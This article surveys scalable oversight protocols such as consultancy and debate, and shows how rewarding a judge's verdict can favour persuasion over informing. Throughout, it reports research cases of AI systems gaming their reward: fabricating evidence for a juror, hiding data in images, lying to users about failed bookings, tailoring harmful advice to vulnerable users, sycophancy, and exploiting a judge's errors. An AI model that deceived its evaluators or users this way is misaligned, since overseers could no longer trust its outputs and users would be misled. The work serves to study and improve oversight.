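# Oversight protocols with a human judge or relay between AI systems, and when they reward steering people over informing them

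## What the protocols share and what they pay for

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can train and check AI systems more capable than themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the goal as finding training methods that use AI's growing abilities to help people give such systems accurate feedback. Several of the best-known proposals have a human bottleneck, meaning that what the AI systems know can affect the result only through what one person or a small group says or does. That person might judge an argument, state a probability or answer a question. What the person does then determines the size of the AI systems' reward, the number that training pushes them to increase.

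The difficulty comes from training on human feedback, a method already in wide use. People say which samples of a system's behaviour they prefer, and training shifts the system towards those preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that non-experts could train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by choosing between pairs of short clips, while giving feedback on less than 1% of their behaviour. An algorithm fits a reward function that explains the choices, and the system learns by trial and error to score well on that function. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, in under an hour of an evaluator's time.

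A backflip suits the method because it is hard to specify but easy to recognise. In another task from the same work, a robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The evaluators approved, and the training rewarded only their approval. The researchers kept the reward rule and solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

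That repair was possible because a better view shows whether a hand is holding something. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by how much of the work a person can follow. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. Others, such as the backflip, are too hard for them to demonstrate, but they can still recognise a good performance. On still harder tasks, a person can study the finished answer and be unable to tell whether it is right, because the flaw is too subtle to notice. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. Adding more judges helps with careless slips but does little about systematic error, meaning a mistake that judges reliably make on a certain kind of input. Training a system for approval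 steers it towards that kind of input.

The remedies are still proposals and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Four protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for who sends which messages to whom, who decides, and how each AI system earns its reward. The judge is the person whose decision sets the reward. In many experiments, a weaker model stands in for that person. The verdict is the judge's final output, which can be a choice, a rating or a probability.

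In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer while the judge questions it, and the judge then picks an answer. The adviser earns reward when the judge picks the answer it argued for.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and the judge names the winner. Each earns a reward for winning, so one system's gain is the other's loss.

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes market making, in which one model predicts what a person will finally believe about a question, a second model supplies arguments, and the person states a belief. The predictor is rewarded for accuracy, and the arguer for making the person believe something far from the current prediction.

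Armstrong's *Humans as a truth channel* describes message passing, in which one AI explains a subject to a person and a second AI then asks that person a yes-or-no question. Both AIs earn reward when the answer is accurate.

Of these protocols, consultancy is the closest to ordinary training on human feedback. Experimenters usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues explain that this simulates a worst case in which people's ratings do not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

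### What the reward depends on

All four protocols fit one model. An AI system sends a person a message m, the person responds with a = h(m), and the AI receives a reward R(a). In a debate, m is the transcript and a is the name of the winner. For the robot, m was a video clip and a was the evaluator's preference. The function h covers everything the person does between receiving m and responding, which includes following the argument but also trusting a confident tone, losing patience, or misjudging depth on a screen.

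R depends only on the person's output, not on what they understood. If two messages m and m′ produce the same output, so that h(m) = h(m′), they earn the same reward, even if m taught the person the subject and m′ fooled them. Training favors whatever messages make R(h(m)) large, which can include messages that exploit any quirk of h.

Here, "understanding" means the ability to answer new questions on the matter that the AI's messages did not answer directly, which an experimenter could test. Armstrong similarly counts a person as understanding a subject if they can answer many questions about it. Understanding in this sense requires more than a correct verdict, which may be luck, or a justified verdict, which requires good grounds and perhaps nothing else.

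An example from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, shows that a person can be justified in accepting an AI's claim without understanding much about its subject. An AI claims that a long conference schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says. One check is therefore weak protection against a single conflict among 500 requirements, but repeated checks are good at catching a sloppy schedule. If a tenth of the requirements fail, 29 independent random checks will miss every failure less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). An organiser who accepts the schedule after 29 passes has good reason to think it is not sloppy, but may have no idea which sessions would have to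 move if a speaker cancelled.

Extra checks also have a drawback, because each one is another chance to reject sound work by mistake. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, one failed check ends the review with a rejection. If an organiser wrongly fails a sound requirement once in a hundred checks, a perfect schedule would pass all 29 checks only about 75% of the time.

### The prosecutor's investigation

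A judge can have good grounds for a verdict that is wrong, and whoever chooses what evidence to gather can exploit this. The standard example comes from the economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant, and both she and the prosecutor know that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants a just verdict, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (at exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts). The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly.

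If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation settles every case, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a blunter investigation. It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant, and for an innocent one it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, the expected results are:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
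|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 people with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the judge believes each of them is guilty with probability 0.5, and she convicts all 60. She reasons correctly, and nobody has lied to her. She knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions. Yet she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, because she convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 of the innocent ones. She would also have been right 70 times if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

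The figure of 60% is a ceiling because, when a judge updates correctly on honest reports, her beliefs across all possible results must average out to her starting belief, which here is 0.3. No honest investigation can therefore bring her to 0.5 in more than 0.3/0.5 of cases. The prosecutor reaches the ceiling by leaving her at 0.5, just enough to convict, in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%. Her average belief is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as required.

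If the judge instead convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor can secure convictions in at most 0.3/0.9 of cases, or one in three. Out of 100 defendants, about 33 are convicted, 30 of them guilty, so the judge is right about 97 times. Only the judge's threshold for conviction has changed, and the prosecutor is as self-interested as before.

Changing the adviser's reward can do even more. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender discloses everything when its payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief (curving upwards, so that extreme beliefs give a higher payoff on average than middling ones), and discloses nothing when the function is concave. Suppose the prosecutor's payoff were the distance between the judge's final belief and 0.3. Full disclosure would then give an average payoff of 0.42, and the blunt investigation only 0.24. The people who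 train an AI system choose its reward, so they may be able to use this result to encourage disclosure.

*Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the model could help with persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that getting an AI to reveal everything is straightforward if it must tell the truth, but that the bigger challenge is getting it to be truthful, which the model doesn't address. Charlie Steiner added that an AI's messages might lead a real judge to depart from Bayes's rule. Both problems make the judge's position worse, because her 70% assumed an honest prosecutor and flawless reasoning, and a human bottleneck doesn't guarantee either.

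### When paying for the output is paying for understanding

Rewarding the output a amounts to rewarding understanding when three conditions hold together:

- The output faces a check, against the truth or against an opponent.
- The AI cannot foresee the question when it composes its message.
- No route from message to output is cheaper than understanding.

The prosecutor's reward was R(a), one point per conviction whatever the facts. If we instead check each verdict against the truth, y, and reward him with R(a, y), he gets one point when the two match. His best investigation is then the one that fully informs the judge, who decides all 100 cases correctly. But y is scarce. Trainers who had it for every question would need no judge. They already know the answers to some questions, and they learn the answers to others too late to use them.

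An opponent is a substitute for y. Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the trial, a defence lawyer who could order tests would choose the ones that separate the 30 innocent people in the convicted group from the 30 guilty.

How much competition achieves depends on the competitors' goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) extended the prosecutor model to a user who talks with several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's goals. Their central assumption is that some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours better treatments but is also biased towards one company's drugs. If every relevant company has a model in the market, the biases cancel. They prove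 that under this assumption, and some further conditions on what the conversations can convey, the doctor ends up about as well off as with a single, perfectly aligned adviser.

Contestants who care only about winning do not satisfy the assumption. Each medical model's goals give some weight to the patient. But if a prosecutor wants only convictions and a defender wants only acquittals, neither goal depends on guilt, and no average of the two comes near the goals of a judge who cares about guilt above all. The same is true of debaters rewarded only for winning. Collina and colleagues also discuss a 2020 result by Ravindran and Cui, which shows that senders with exactly opposed interests reveal everything in equilibrium if a technical condition holds. That condition fails whenever the world has more possible states than the receiver has actions, as it does when a judge gives a two-way verdict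 on a complicated question. The case for debate therefore has to rest on whether judges can recognise a refutation, not on the general benefits of competition.

A person's output can pass the check even if they know nothing about the subject. If the AI knows that the question will be "Is the bridge safe?", and the bridge is safe, the message "Say yes" earns the full reward. Armstrong saw the same problem with a fixed list of questions, since the AI will optimise for the answers on the list. He proposes drawing a single question at random from a large collection, without the first AI knowing which it will be. In the model, the output becomes a = h(m, q), where chance picks the question q after the AI has fixed its message m, so the AI has to do well on average over every possible q. A message could simply list the answers to 20 questions, but nobody could read a list of ten million, so explaining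 the subject becomes the practical way to raise the average.

The organiser's random checks also work because the AI can't predict which requirements the organiser will pick, so it has to get them all right. But these checks test only the schedule, so testing the person's understanding requires asking the person randomly chosen questions.

Even strict grading against the truth fails if a system can produce the right output without the understanding that the task was supposed to require. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems met their objectives in unintended ways, describes a system called CycleGAN that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then rebuild each photograph from its map. Its designers meant it to learn what buildings and roads look like, but it learned to hide the photograph's details in the map as a faint pattern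 that people could not see. In one case, the rebuilt photograph perfectly reproduced the black dots on a white roof, although the map showed plain grey there. The system learned this shortcut even though training strictly compared each rebuilt photograph with the original. When a person relays words from one AI to another, the corresponding shortcut is a phrase that the person repeats without understanding it and the second AI decodes.

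When models are rewarded for persuasion, the easy ways to earn the reward are more familiar. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Unlike the economists' prosecutor, these models had no duty to report honestly. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to address a juror, a larger model that stated its probability of conviction after every turn. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a juror that started at 0.1, one model's average rise went from 0.49 before training to 0.86 after it, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims went from about one per game to more than six.

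Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt used. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability of conviction, but ordinary logical argument was also associated with it. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could favour whichever were easiest to find. The fabrication need not have been deliberate, because the models became worse during training at recognising invented claims as false. The links between tactics and conviction are correlations, and the juror was a model. A human juror might have caught more of the inventions, but the reward still would not have distinguished them from logical argument.

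The trained model fabricated evidence in 73% of games with a neutral juror that started at 0.5, and in nearly all games with the stubborn juror, which was harder to convince. In the economists' trial, a more demanding standard of proof gets the judge better information, but there the prosecutor has to report honestly, whereas nothing enforced honesty in these games.

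## One adviser and one judge

Researchers testing debate introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for comparing two arguing models with a single one, according to Zhang and colleagues. Consultancy also resembles a person reading a chatbot's answer and deciding whether to believe it.

In each round, the adviser receives a question, usually with two possible answers, and is told which answer to defend. It writes an argument, then answers the judge's questions for a fixed number of turns. It earns a reward of 1 if the judge picks the answer it defended and 0 otherwise. In some versions, the judge instead states a probability for each answer, and the adviser's reward rises with the probability the judge gives to the answer it defended.

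### Who chooses the answer

In assigned consultancy, the usual experimental version, the adviser is told at random which answer to defend, so its claims carry no information about which answer is correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note two practical advantages. A judge who always agrees with the adviser scores only 50%, and the experiment contains as many wrong claims as right ones, so it can measure how judges respond to each equally well. The drawback is that no assistant in use is wrong half the time.

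In open consultancy, the model picks the answer it will defend. This simulates ordinary use, where an assistant gives the answer it favours and the judge knows that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues explain that Roger, who coined the term in 2024, meant a stricter version in which an evaluator rates how likely the chosen answer is to be correct, and the model is trained with that rating as its reward. Most experiments skip this training and just ask an existing model for its answer, which makes the adviser less convincing.

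Double consultancy gives the judge an argument for each answer, but neither adviser replies to the other. Comparing it with debate therefore shows what rebuttals add.

### What training for persuasion does to the reward

In an invented example, a judge accepts the adviser's answer 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, and a coin toss decides which answer the adviser defends. Out of 100 questions, the judge answers correctly on 45 of the 50 where the adviser defends the true answer and 20 of the 50 where it defends a false one. The adviser's truth advantage, meaning its expected reward for arguing the true answer minus its expected reward for arguing a false one, is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Now suppose training for persuasion raises the two acceptance rates to 97% and 90%.

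| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 90% | 97% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 60% | 90% |
| Adviser's mean reward | 0.75 | 0.935 |
| Judge's accuracy | 65% | 53.5% |
| Truth advantage | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Anyone watching only the reward would think the training had gone well. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting more wrong answers, because it had been rejecting 40% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones.

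The judge accepts right answers at rate *p* and wrong ones at rate *f*. The adviser's mean reward is (*p* + *f*)/2, while the judge's accuracy is 1/2 + (*p* − *f*)/2. Training therefore pushes up *p* + *f*, but accuracy depends on *p* − *f*.

If the adviser may choose its answer, the difference also determines what it learns to argue for. Even after the training in the example, an adviser that knows the truth does slightly better on average by arguing for it (0.97 against 0.90), but this may not hold for every kind of question. Suppose that on one kind the truth sounds odd, so the judge accepts it half the time and accepts a popular misconception 70% of the time. The truth advantage there is −0.20, so the reward teaches the adviser to argue for the misconception.

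Open consultancy can also hide the damage. If the same judge has an adviser that is right on 75% of questions, the judge's accuracy is 77.5% before the training (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40) and 75.25% after it. A judge who accepted every answer would score 75%. So accuracy has dropped by only about two points, even though the training has removed nearly everything the judge contributed.

### Why accuracy can mislead

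*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) presents an extreme case, a made-up protocol called OpenTrust, to show what is wrong with ranking protocols by the judge's accuracy. The adviser picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly try to answer correctly. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score higher on accuracy than any protocol in which a weak judge sometimes overrules a strong adviser, even though it involves no oversight. Its truth advantage is zero, because the adviser is rewarded as much for lying as for telling the truth.

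Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object to assigned consultancy as a baseline. If debate beats it, this shows that always hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They think that is worth knowing, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of several protocols is best. A judge with no adviser is also an awkward baseline, at least for accuracy, because in many experiments the AI systems can read a text that the judge cannot (an information asymmetry).

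Their alternative is to run a protocol twice on each question, with the adviser arguing once for the true answer and once for the false one, and to compare the scores. They call the result the agent score difference. Its logarithmic form is log *p*₁ − log *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an adviser argue for it, and *p*₀ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing an adviser argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. With plain probabilities as the reward, the truth advantage would be 0.20. The two probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations.

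The older results are still of some use despite the criticism of accuracy. When a coin flip assigns the answers and the reward is 1 or 0, accuracy is 1/2 plus half the truth advantage, so either figure can be calculated from the other. This formula no longer holds when the model chooses its own answer. The new measure also has a weakness, acknowledged by its inventors, in that it assumes a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves much as a really dishonest model would.

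A small test of the measure used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and five adviser set-ups, some with a calculator that the judge lacked. Consultancy did worse than a judge with no adviser, a baseline in which the "adviser" scores by agreeing with what the judge already believes. It also did worse than a protocol in which the judge read one argument and asked no questions. Letting the judge ask questions seems to have given the adviser more chances to mislead it. This result covers one small model on easy problems, and a person might ask better questions.

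### Training for approval

The numbers above are invented and show only what could happen. The best-known attempt to find this effect with real people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which is now dated because it used models with about seven billion parameters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human feedback, or on an inexpensive approximation of it, and then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training.

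One task was to answer a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and pieces of words) and argue for the answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each output and could consult the passage. The other task was to write a program. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The judges earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one that imitated people's ratings of similar arguments and one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

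| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Judges evaluating programs spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the outputs were harder to fault. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might switch from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case,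 the trained model's program got past its evaluator despite passing only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% and did not get past its evaluator.

How much of this comes from ordinary training is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the original code made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Their criticism is about how the models came to produce these outputs. Careful, paid judges still accepted a great many wrong ones, but the table is poor evidence of what a sound training run would do.

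In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, about temptations such as drugs or theft. Some users rewarded encouragement to give in, and the model learned to encourage them.

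When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model also learned to identify them from what they said about themselves. It gave them harmful advice and gave everyone else sensible advice. The model of a human bottleneck uses a single function from message to response, which is too simple once an AI system can tell people apart. People respond differently, so the system can earn more reward by finding out which kind of person it is talking to. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer.

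Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. All the users were simulated and some of the settings were contrived, as the researchers say, so the experiments cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

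A few months later, a milder case occurred with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that went out on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to shape its models, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes in the update, but it did attribute a failure in a product used by many millions of people to the kind of reward that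 Williams and colleagues had simulated.

### A judge model under pressure

The clearest measurement so far of a judge becoming less reliable under training comes from an experiment without human participants. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without access to the solutions. Training reinforced the answers it accepted. Zhou also checked every answer against the correct one, but did not use the results in training. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct went from 0.209 to 0.202.

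This is judge hacking: raising one's reward by exploiting the judge's errors without being more correct. Zhou gives the full breakdown for only one of three runs. In that run, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. The truth advantage fell from 0.31 to 0.06, close to the drop in the invented example. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the judge's acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 0.03.

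Using other judges gave only limited protection. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which the model had never faced in training, also became more likely to accept its wrong answers. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after it in the same run. If all the judges go by how plausible an answer looks, an answer that looks more plausible gets past all of them. This is again a systematic error, which a larger panel doesn't average out.

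Zhou also calculates how far the share of answers the judge accepts can exceed the share that are correct. Let *A* be the share of answers that are correct, *F* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, and *N* the rate at which the judge rejects right ones. The judge accepts a share *A*(1 − *N*) + (1 − *A*)*F* of all answers, so the gap is (1 − *A*)*F* − *AN*, which can never exceed 1 − *A*. In the main experiment this limit was 0.79 and the gap reached about 0.74.

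Accuracy was that low because Zhou had stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it got about 84% right and the gap was only 0.09. The figures of 0.94 and 0.20 show what can happen on questions where a model is usually wrong and its judge can't tell, which are the questions scalable oversight is for. They aren't typical of school mathematics, which is now easy for models.

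### People who know that the adviser is usually right

None of this shows how well people do with an adviser that nobody has trained to fool them. Bowman and colleagues reported an encouraging result in an influential 2022 experiment, where people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those transcripts in the published version of their work on confirmation bias. On the factual questions, participants who ended up right had taken fewer turns with the model than those who ended up wrong (4.5 against 5.6 on average), and accuracy was highest when they had not talked to it at all. That pattern fits a simple strategy of answering if you know and otherwise going with the model, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't. The pattern did not appear on the other task,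 where the questions were about long stories.

They then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Most participants knew little about these subjects. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three out of four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

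Half of them had first read a model-written argument for each answer, much as in double consultancy. They reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. The others reached 69%, which was significantly worse than the model. An exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which the person got the right answer although the model had given a wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several probing questions. In another 20, the model had simply switched to arguing for the right answer. People would get neither kind of help from a more consistent adviser.

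The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; GPT-4's actual accuracy was again 75%. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The guided group got 73% right and the unguided group 74%. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and got 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106.

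The research's effect on people's confidence is more worrying than the scores. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and also, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Their notes suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and counted that in the AI's favour. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

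Some of it may be more reasonable than the name suggests. If a source is right three times in four and you can't find anything against its answer, it is sensible to believe that answer with about 75% confidence, even though about a quarter of such answers will be wrong. Failing to find an error is some further evidence for the answer if the search would probably have found one, but here it often wouldn't have. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

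The researchers stress that they tested only two simple forms of help, so their null results are little evidence about stronger protocols. They also say they know of no published test with human judges in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model as the adviser. They point out that an adviser can influence a judge who never consults it, because someone who can guess what a capable model would say may lean that way before a debate or any other procedure begins. They call this an implicit consultancy effect, and nobody seems to have tested a protocol against it directly.

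### Answering first

One response is to keep the single adviser but change the judge's task. In Zhou's experiments, a judge model told to work out the problem itself and then compare still accepted 72% of wrong answers, apparently because the adviser's answer influenced its own working. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the adviser's, the figure fell to 1.2%. Training against this stricter judge kept the false acceptance rate at zero.

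If the judge reaches an answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. The rate of false acceptance therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate, which was about 7% in this case.

But that means the judge could solve about 93% of the problems it was judging, while the model it judged, forbidden to reason, got about 20% right. Scalable oversight has to deal with the opposite case, where the model is more capable than the judge. The participants in Recchia's first experiment committed to an answer before they heard from the model, and were right 55% of the time. Had they accepted the model's answer only when it matched their own, they would have stayed at 55%, because on a two-option question this rule always returns the judge's first answer. With many possible answers, a match is better evidence, since two independent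 solvers rarely make the same mistake. Even then, the rule is most useful to judges who can already solve most of the problems themselves.

### Checking claims the judge could not have produced

The random checks of a conference schedule ask less of the judge, who need not be able to build a schedule. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee that allows for human error. It depends on two rates for each check:

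- The false-pass rate, *q*, is the most often that a false claim can pass a check which the person carries out correctly, whatever the adviser says.
- The execution rate, *c*, is the least often that the person carries the check out correctly.

A check exposes a false claim with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so the claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). This assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always passes the claim. Multiplying the upper bounds for successive checks gives an upper bound on the chance of accepting a false claim, and the person accepts once that bound is low enough. The guarantee holds for any adviser, including one that adapts its answers during the review. The adequacy of the adviser's answers matters only for true claims, because unhelpful answers can keep a true claim from being accepted.

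Their worked example is a product of two large matrices. A person could check it by redoing the whole multiplication. Zhang and colleagues assume the person does this correctly with probability 0.938, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. The person could instead use Freivalds' check, which tests whether *AB* = *C* by picking a random list *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes much less arithmetic, and a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. If the person spreads the same total effort over five such checks, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3%, and a correct product passes at least 91% of the time. The person's error rates are assumptions, so the example shows that several small checks can be more reliable than one large one, but not how often they are.

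The results are worse for the schedule. Suppose it has 100 requirements, only one of which fails, and the organiser carries out nine checks in ten correctly. Reducing the chance of a false acceptance to 5% then takes more than 300 checks, which is more work than reading the whole list. Over that many checks, the guarantee for a sound schedule also becomes worthless, since 0.9³⁰⁰ is practically zero.

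Many claims also come with no list of checks, so the judge has to decide what to ask. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models in both roles. On a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without any change, and 15% of its incorrect ones. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku instead accepted more of Sonnet's incorrect answers (32%) than its correct ones (25%). The second difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that questioning still favoured correct answers.

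Prescribed checks avoid this problem only if people can carry them out, even when an adviser lays out accurate answers in a way that makes them hard to check. Nobody has yet measured how often human judges carry out these checks.

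## Two opposed advisers: the rules of debate and the case for honesty

A judge who doesn't know what to ask an adviser could leave the questioning to a second AI system, one that gains by finding mistakes. That is the idea behind debate. The game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
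3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The proposal suggests instructing judges to reward whichever system "said the most useful true thing". The rules don't force either system to defend a falsehood, although experimenters often make one do so to test whether honesty wins. The debates are for training, and a trained system can give its answer without a debate.

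Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. When asked where the judge should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening halfway might have been confident but wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debate also follows a single line of argument. If Alice switches to Hawaii partway through, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater can win by refuting one of the other's claims, whereas competitive debating penalises a team for leaving any argument unanswered.

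### Narrowing a lie to one number

Irving and colleagues use a count of prime numbers to show how a debate can shrink a large false claim. In a version with small numbers, Alice claims there are 173 primes between 1 and 1,024, when there are actually 172. The rules make her split the range in half and state a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

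| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| … | … | … |
| 899 only | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice has to maintain that 899 is prime. Bob points out that 29 × 31 = 899, and the judge can check the multiplication. The judge's only other task was to confirm that each pair of counts added up. Doubling the range would add one more round. The judge now has good grounds for rejecting 173 but understands no better how to count primes.

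### What the opponent supplies

Rewarding an AI for a person's output rewards it for the person's understanding only if the output is checked, the AI can't foresee the question, and there is no easier way to get the output than through understanding. The output is checked against Bob's objections instead of known answers.

Whether they are a good substitute depends on the central assumption of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This holds in the prime game, where Alice must keep inventing counts that fit together and Bob need only point at a wrong one. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question for every other setting. They hope that, if it holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that training two copies of a system against each other will find that strategy.

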